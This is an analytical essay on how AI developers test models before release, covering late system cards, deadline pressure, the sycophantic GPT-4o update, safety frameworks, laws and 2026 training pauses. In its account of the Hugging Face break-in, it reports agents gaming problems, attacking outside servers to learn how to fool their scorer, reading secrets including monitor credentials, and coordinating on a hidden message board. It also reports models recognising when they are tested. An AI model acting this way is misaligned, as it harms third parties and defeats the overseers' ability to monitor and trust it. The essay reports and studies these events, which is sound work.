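Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its model card (Google's term for a system card) about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a card about six weeks later. OpenAI published the card for Deep Research 23 days late. It later published none for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model.

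A late card does not prove that the developer tested too little, since it may have finished the tests and been slow to write them up. But until the card is published, customers are using a model whose testing they cannot check. A developer also has less reason to be thorough if it doesn't have to show its results at launch. Before California's disclosure law took effect in 2026, City AM quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as pointing out that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

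OpenAI published its two most recent flagship system cards, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and the card for GPT-6 Astra, on the day each model launched. This lets customers read the test results but gives outsiders no time to raise objections before the release.

The first version of a card may also need correcting. Six days after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI revised the section on the model's behaviour. It added that finding no failures in a test does not prove the model is reliable in other settings, and removed a chart to reduce confusion. Because the release was staged, subscribers were only just getting access, and OpenAI could correct the card before most customers had the model.

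A system card published on time can also contain bad news. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 had at first become less resistant to jailbreaks, and that it had responded by changing which requests the models refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, welcomed this plain reporting. But OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading over time. If so, a developer would need to spend more time testing each new model to learn as much as it did about the last.

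### Warnings about monitoring during tests

Pressure to launch can also make the testing itself less safe. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees told executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could launch on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

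The two employees also said that OpenAI introduced no further security measures afterwards, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns. Pusateri also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its development work.

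These emails are better evidence of deadline pressure than most of the earlier accounts because The New York Times saw messages written at the time. But they concern the precautions around the tests and do not show that OpenAI shortened any test. A developer could run every test for as long as planned and still fail to watch what the model was doing.

After the break-in, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, including tests, and paused any work that did not meet the new rules. It made these changes within weeks, while preparing a major launch. This suggests it could have monitored the earlier tests more closely if executives had been willing to accept some delay.

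### Is competition the cause?

The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. But one person familiar with o3's testing gave a slightly different reason: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". A company without rivals might also hurry to sell a product customers wanted, although it would lose less by waiting.

Some of the dates fit the competitive explanation. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, when it had no close rival. It launched GPT-4o the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. If OpenAI wanted to launch before the conference, that would explain why its leaders kept to the date even when testers asked for more time. But the timing could have been a coincidence, and the people who spoke to The Washington Post blamed OpenAI's leaders without naming a competitor.

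Smaller steps between models could also explain shorter tests, but the evidence here does not support that. If it were the reason, major upgrades should get longer tests than minor ones. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, although it found no distinct jump in biological ability from GPT-6 Astra. Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking. The comparison is weak because the two teams ran different tests. The drop in refusals that SecureBio found also shows that a model can behave quite differently from its predecessor even when its abilities have hardly changed.

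The Financial Times's sources described less thorough tests, and both METR and Apollo thought that short access had limited what they could conclude. Automation certainly accounts for some of the time saved, but testers would have had little reason to complain if it had only made the same work faster.

Developers may also spread testing over a longer period. The GPT-4o team had tested an earlier version before the final week, and OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass tests of their behaviour before staff can use them widely. Counting only the last days before a launch therefore exaggerates the decline in testing time. But earlier results are useful only if the model does not change much afterwards, and GPT-6.2 Astra was still changing 11 days before its release.

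More testers could make up for fewer days. Apollo, AISI, SecureBio and at least two other outside organisations evaluated Astra, in addition to the four red-teaming firms. If nine teams each test a model during the same week, they do nine weeks of work. Working out whether total testing effort has risen or fallen since GPT-4 would require knowing how many people, including OpenAI's own staff, tested each model and how long they spent.

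Competition could still be a factor, because these explanations cover how a developer can test faster but not why it launches sooner. A developer with better tools and more staff could run many more tests on the old schedule, but OpenAI has released upgrades about every two months. At that pace, about three newer models would be ready by the time one had spent six months in testing. Competition gives OpenAI a strong reason to use the time it saves to launch earlier, though impatient customers and investors do too.

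OpenAI does not always put speed first. It delayed Astra in summer 2026, but only after a public break-in and a finding that the model might be unusually dangerous. The accounts of GPT-4o and o3 describe more ordinary launches, where testers had no comparable incident or finding to cite.

Deadline pressure on testing at OpenAI is well documented. Competition is probably one of its main causes, but the evidence for that is weaker. The New York Times's account of the emails mentions a release schedule but no rival, and the people who blamed rivals spoke anonymously. OpenAI's internal schedules could settle the question if they showed how long it had planned to test each model and whether it cut that time after a competitor's launch.

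## What testing missed, and the case for learning after release

Longer testing prevents harm only if testers look for the fault that causes it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because it flattered users, a fault that none of the company's standard tests measured. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, so a later launch would not have prevented the damage. OpenAI argues that some faults are discovered only when people use a model. Critics, including a former OpenAI employee who oversaw the company's safety reports, think finding faults this way is becoming too dangerous.

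### The update that flattered users

A chatbot is sycophantic when it tells people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

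By early May 2025, about a year after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers test many small changes to the training separately and combine the good ones into a single model. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure accuracy or safety, and others measure whether users like the answer. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

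The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of each user and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their feedback probably made the problem worse.

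An invented example shows how changes that look harmless can add up. Suppose the main training signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If feedback carries 30% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.62. At 45%, the scores swap and training favours flattery. If three changes each added 15 percentage points to the weight of feedback, starting from zero, any one or two of them would look fine, but all three together would train the model to flatter.

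OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good. So did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Experienced staff also talk to each new model before launch, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these staff thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

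OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But its launch process included no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but mainly to track its progress.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few testers' unease. It launched the update because the users in the trial had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

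The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault lasting less than a week could still reach a very large number of people.

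### Time, incentives or a missing test?

This failure happened mostly because OpenAI had not included a test of whether the model would approve of bad plans. A tester can check this by describing a bad plan to the model, and software can repeat the check thousands of times a day. Running the tests OpenAI did have for more days would probably have produced the same good results.

A longer A/B test could have made the decision worse by making OpenAI more certain that users liked the model without showing whether it was good for them. If 55% of users prefer a flattering model, a trial with 1,000 comparisons would put the figure between about 52% and 58%, and one with 100,000 would narrow the range to between 54.7% and 55.3%. OpenAI's test also relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal, so it was badly suited to catching a fault that the signal had helped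 cause.

Another week might have helped the expert testers work out what they had noticed. A trial with volunteers who described their complaints in words might also have exposed the problem quickly, since public use exposed it in about two days. OpenAI has since said it will sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase of this kind. Either step would have delayed the update by days rather than months.

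Incentives probably played some part. People who enjoy using a chatbot come back to it, and some subscribe, so even a developer without rivals has a commercial reason to trust users' ratings. OpenAI's account mentions neither a deadline nor a competitor, but this is only weak evidence that it faced no pressure from either, because the company was explaining its own mistake and had little reason to disclose an embarrassing motive.

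OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the numbers look good. It also concluded that no launch is "small", having expected the April update to be subtle and not announced it. Developers that release frequent upgrades are especially likely to underestimate one, since each seems too minor to need a full review.

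### *Raine v. OpenAI*

One lawsuit links hurried testing of GPT-4o to a death. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch up to 13 May 2024 to get ahead of Google, and compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to meet that date.

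OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court in November 2025. It attributed the death to misuse of the chatbot and said ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. The case was still pending at the end of 2025, and no court had ruled on whether OpenAI cut its testing short or whether that contributed to his death.

The allegation of a one-week test matches what people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post in 2024. The newspaper published its account more than a year before the lawsuit, so the complaint may simply repeat it. The newspaper's sources did not name a competitor, so the claim about Google would be new evidence if internal documents or testimony supported it.

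Even if both claims were proved, they would leave a gap of 11 months between the launch and Adam's death. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times in that period, and each update was another chance to find and correct a dangerous pattern. The sycophantic update of April 2025 cannot have played a part, because OpenAI released it almost two weeks after he died. A court could also hold OpenAI liable for a defective product without deciding whether a longer test would have found the defect.

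The type of test matters too. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Testers who send a model single questions about suicide would not discover this, however many days they had. They would need to imitate a distressed person who returns night after night. Software can do this fairly quickly once somebody has thought of it. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that such use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. This suggests extra weeks of testing in May 2024 would have gone mostly to other risks.

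### Harm before any launch

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing its models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI gave its agents problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Some were so hard that the benchmark's creators suspected they were impossible. An internal research prototype led the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Both ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products.

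The agents turned one of OpenAI's file-sharing systems into a message board. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the events of 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. They found that 1,200 agents had sent about 70,000 messages on the board and that 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended, but saw a risk that the automatic scorer would detect this. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

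The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool meant to monitor them. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. As with the sycophantic update, training had encouraged behaviour the company did not want.

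OpenAI had several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that models under test are reaching the open internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide the evaluation need not stop |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
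| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, a day after the main attack began and 11 days before it found evidence of its agents' role. If it had held the model back for another two weeks, it could have taken the attack into account before selling it, but Hugging Face would have suffered the same damage. Longer testing can also increase the risk of such an attack, because it gives badly contained agents more time to escape.

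Stopping to investigate would have helped much more. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first warning in late May and the main attack, and it has admitted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Pressure to launch may have contributed. The New York Times reported that executives had told employees who raised concerns about monitoring that tests had to move quickly. But nobody has shown that on-call staff let the evaluation continue in June because of a launch date, and the model that led the attack was not for sale.

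OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the break-in the most severe activity of this kind that the company has identified from its models. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in. Rules that apply only when a developer sells a model would not cover such cases, and Constantin reports that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal prototype. To prevent such harm, a developer has to isolate and monitor its models from the moment they can act, and be ready to stop its own tests.

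### The case for releasing in steps

OpenAI set out its argument for iterative deployment in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025. The argument starts from a change in the company's view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, but it now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

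If a sudden leap is coming, a developer can learn little about the dangerous system from today's systems, so it should practise by treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI cites its handling of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as an example of that approach. If progress is gradual, each system resembles the next, and the developer can make the next one safer by learning from the current one.

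Releasing models in steps is supposed to help in two ways. Users try things that testers did not think of, and so find faults the tests missed. Society also gets time to adapt, because schools, employers and lawmakers can respond to a series of modest changes more easily than to one large one.

Releasing a model to many users can expose rare faults that testing misses. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. A test with 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of showing it. If 500 million people each have one conversation in a week, it will appear about 500 times. But the developer learns from those cases only if it recognises them, and user ratings may not reveal the fault. For example, a user whose delusion a chatbot has encouraged may well press the thumbs-up button.

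OpenAI found further support for its approach. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. When some staff began using the model, it failed in new ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July, the day it found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

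This is good evidence that real use reveals faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for releasing models to the public early, because OpenAI learned these lessons from a small group inside the company. A developer that contains its model properly could use it internally for longer and learn many of the same lessons before customers encounter the faults.

### Brundage and the history of GPT-2

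Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in the 2025 statement. In February 2019, OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text. It then released larger versions one at a time, ending with the full model that November. Brundage, who worked on the release, argues that this was entirely consistent with iterative deployment because OpenAI moved in steps and learned from each one.

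Brundage has the better case on the history. OpenAI did release GPT-2 in steps, and a developer that expects gradual progress can still be cautious with a model whose effects it does not yet understand. The full version turned out to do little obvious damage, but that does not show the caution was excessive, because OpenAI had to decide before it knew the outcome.

Brundage's larger concern is the burden of proof, because he thinks the statement tips OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The sycophantic update, released the following month, fits this description. OpenAI launched it when testers had a suspicion but no proof, although suspicion had been enough to justify waiting with GPT-2.

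Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of OpenAI, thought the statement was mostly very good given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of those assumptions in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that each model resembles the last. The long-running model and the Hugging Face agents both surprised OpenAI, despite its years of experience with earlier systems.

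### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. He resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

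Robinson argues that a company that improves its guardrails after finding problems is bound to have periodic failures. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his warning that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable". He cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example. He thinks AI companies should work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe.

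Robinson also wrote that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". He might have stayed to press for larger changes, but he and his colleagues were too busy to consider them often, let alone make them. He wants stronger incentives for safety from outside the company. He had hired a public relations firm by the time he published the essay, but said the decision to speak out was his alone.

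OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Pusateri also listed improvements under way, including tighter security in test environments, more work with outside evaluators, and monitoring that catches worrying behaviour earlier in training.

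Recent evidence supported the claim about holding models back. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that OpenAI had shelved a new version of Astra that same week after it failed the company's own safety tests. But such a decision requires a test that the model can fail, and the sycophantic update had passed every test OpenAI gave it. Several of the promised improvements also address weaknesses that the break-in had exposed, which is the pattern Robinson was criticising.

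His comparison with other industries has limits. Nuclear engineers understand how a reactor can fail far better than anyone understands how a frontier model can. Robinson himself calls the AI industry's measures of how well its systems match human values "coarse", and longer testing with them may not teach testers much more. Aviation also became safer partly by investigating crashes. But airlines do not carry passengers on uncertified aircraft, and an investigation can ground a whole fleet.

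### Which harms a developer can afford to learn from

Whether trial and error becomes safer over time depends on how fast the chance of a serious failure falls and how fast the damage from one grows. Suppose each new model is 20% less likely than the last to have a serious failure, because the developer has learned from experience, but a failure would do 50% more damage because the model is more capable. Expected harm then rises by 20% with each release (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2), and after ten releases it is about six times as high. If the damage grew by only 20% each time, expected harm would fall by 4% per release. OpenAI's argument holds only if learning outpaces the growth in damage, and Robinson thinks it no longer does. Neither has published figures that would show who is right.

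The answer also differs from one kind of harm to another.

| Kind of harm | Longer testing before launch | Learning after release |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, visible and reversible, such as flattery | Helps if testers measure the fault | Works well if the developer responds quickly |
| Private or gradual, such as emotional dependence | Helps if tests imitate months of use | Works slowly, and only if the developer looks for it |
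| Severe or irreversible, such as help with a biological weapon | Essential, though it can miss things | Comes too late for the first victims |
| Damage by a model still under test | Does not help unless the test itself is secure | Comes too late, because the harm precedes release |

OpenAI's case for learning after release is strongest for faults in tone, accuracy and everyday usefulness. Users notice most of these soon, the company can restore an older model within about a day, and months of extra testing would keep a useful product from everyone to avoid a fairly small harm. The same approach is hard to defend for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, or for one that anyone can download and the developer can't recall, because the harm from a single failure could outweigh the value of everything learned from release.

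Private and gradual harms fall between these cases. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update quickly, in part because many people found it irritating and complained in public. A teenager in distress may tell nobody but the chatbot. The developer can't wait for complaints to discover such harm, but it can study conversations, with suitable protection for privacy, or work with doctors.

Developers also need time between releases to learn from how people use their models. If a developer releases an upgrade every two months, a harm that develops slowly may not become visible until several newer models are out. When competition speeds up launches, it therefore weakens iterative deployment as well as testing, unless developers also find faults faster.

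## What can hold a release back

No outside rule guarantees a minimum time for testing an AI model before its launch. Developers' safety frameworks can require stronger safeguards, and laws in California and Europe make developers assess risks, but the developer sets the timetable. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and held back some models. Most of these pauses followed an incident, and each company decided when to resume.

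### How a test result triggers a safeguard

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels. According to The Decoder, a model with High capability needs safeguards before release, while one with Critical capability needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and can advise against a launch, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

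On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, at which a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI slowed the release as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began the release two days later, 27 days after its first finding. The rating required added safeguards but no waiting period, so OpenAI could release the model as soon as management thought the safeguards were adequate.

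Some safeguards cost money for as long as the developer uses them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work being monitored. If a developer is short of chips, this leaves it with less compute to sell to customers.

OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework, most of which Axios dated to 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. By late September the company wanted developers to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Its long-term goal is a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. This would move the main check from launch to training, and the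 Hugging Face break-in showed that harm can begin during training. It is less clear who would do the checking. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

Anthropic's framework is less closely tied to individual launches. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its current models together, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic must bring in outside reviewers only in some cases, such as when it has cut important information from a report on a very advanced model. It asks them to comment within 30 days but does not have to wait for their comments before going ahead.

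A framework can make testing more rushed. Anthropic's original policy required a full round of tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) recorded that the company once finished three days late because its staff took longer to do the tests properly. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months after finding that the old schedule led teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

### When a competitor goes ahead

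In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

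The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous model, another may add little to the total. OpenAI could therefore meet the condition just when competition is fiercest, and it would judge for itself whether it had done so. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

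Anthropic made a larger change to its safety policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, from 2023, the company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic makes no unconditional promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations itself.

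Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for having contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic would then wait until its own protections were at least as good. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt too, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

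The threshold for these promises is high. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research has probably doubled the pace of progress. Even above that threshold, neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and none can be sure how careful the others are. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and under the policy it would strongly consider doing so, but the decision is left to its executives.

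Google's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in 2025, requires a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches a "critical capability level." Google warns that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

| Developer | What a dangerous result requires | Who decides | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 text, under revision | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development | Management, on the advice of an internal group | May adjust its requirements, under four conditions |
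| Anthropic, July 2026 text | A risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and Trust too | No promise to delay unless it has a clear lead |
| Google, 2025 text | A safety case before general release | An internal governance body | May not follow all of its own protocols |

A single careless developer could therefore give all three companies a reason to relax their standards. Each company would be following its own policy, and each relaxation would make the next easier to justify.

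Anthropic's defence is that a developer that stops alone can make the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened but wants to prepare for it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new policy on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

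In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken a promise, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot keep one.

Anthropic's argument is strongest against a long pause with no end date, and much less convincing as a reason to avoid a few more weeks of testing. With its cash reserves, Anthropic could have launched three weeks late without ending its safety research. The old policy was weak because it could require a pause of any length, but Anthropic could have replaced it with a promise of a shorter pause.

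### What the law requires before a release

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, including how far outside evaluators took part, no later than the day they release a new frontier model. No official has to approve the release, and the developer chooses which tests to run and for how long.

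New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has similar requirements. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the law much closer to California's, which has no such ban.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce any serious risks. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Companies that sign it agree not to put a model on the European market until they have completed a full risk assessment and found the risks acceptable. They also agree to report to the European Commission's AI Office. The code asks them to give their evaluation teams adequate time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and xAI has signed its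 safety chapter. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

None of the three laws sets a minimum testing time. US federal law does not require safety tests before release. Axios reported in August that the federal government reviews new models, but that the process is voluntary and the government has not published the details.

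The government can still act forcefully without a testing law. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). This was a stronger check than any framework that year, but developers cannot plan their tests around an order they do not expect.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside each company, and would limit the pace of development. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the model posed an unacceptable risk. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard and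 let states go further in most areas. Such a law could delay a launch against the developer's wishes. It would also require officials to decide how much risk is acceptable, although experts disagree about how to measure it.

GovAI notes that all three existing laws build on promises that companies had already made in their safety frameworks. But OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their voluntary policies separate from the documents they write to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. A regulator would probably find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy, although SB 53 does forbid misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risks.

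### Fines and lawsuits

Under SB 53, a violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue held at its third-quarter rate for a year, 3% would be about $2 billion, more than twice the $0.9 billion that six weeks without growth would cost it directly. The European fine is therefore large enough to affect a launch decision if the developer thinks the Commission would impose it.

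A lawsuit could cost a developer more. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI had early signs of the problem, and employees had emailed warnings, which bears on whether the attack was foreseeable. The chance that a court will later read such warnings could make them harder for developers to ignore.

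For now, the suit mainly gives developers a reason to secure their test systems. It is less likely to affect how long they test a model before selling it. It concerns damage done during a test, so a victory for California would not establish how much testing a launch requires. A court case can also easily outlast several generations of models.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026.

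| When | Developer | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
| Summer | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Still on hold on 18 August | To gather more evidence that the model would behave as intended |
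| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |
| From November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | To prevent misuse |

On 18 August, OpenAI confirmed its two-week pause. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes it as a pause in some aspects of training, and the company continued with smaller runs and tests. OpenAI also stopped research work that let models run code or use tools with internet access, then restarted each project once it was secure enough. The company said these measures had caused great cost and delays. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote on X that pacing means taking enough time to meet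 a reasonable safety standard, whether by choice or because someone requires it.

Anthropic's summer pause shows how little outsiders can see. On 14 August the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two and a half weeks later, it disclosed that it had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The two statements may have concerned different models. But the pause began after incidents in late July, so it was probably still under way, or had only just ended, on 14 August.

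The six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was the first in the table that did not follow a security incident. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models would need better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It therefore moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said he would extend the delay if necessary.

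Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that day, after falling below their $83 offer price the week before, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the delay took no product off the market, but the rise counts against the idea that shareholders will automatically sell when a company slows down for safety.

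Of these steps, the pause on general releases comes closest to providing extra testing time, because it holds back finished models that customers would buy. It may cost Anthropic little at first, since Fable 5.2 had gone on sale only three weeks earlier and was at or near the top of most rankings. The pause will be harder to maintain if a competitor releases a clearly better model while Anthropic still thinks its filters are inadequate.

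### How much time a delay buys

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate.

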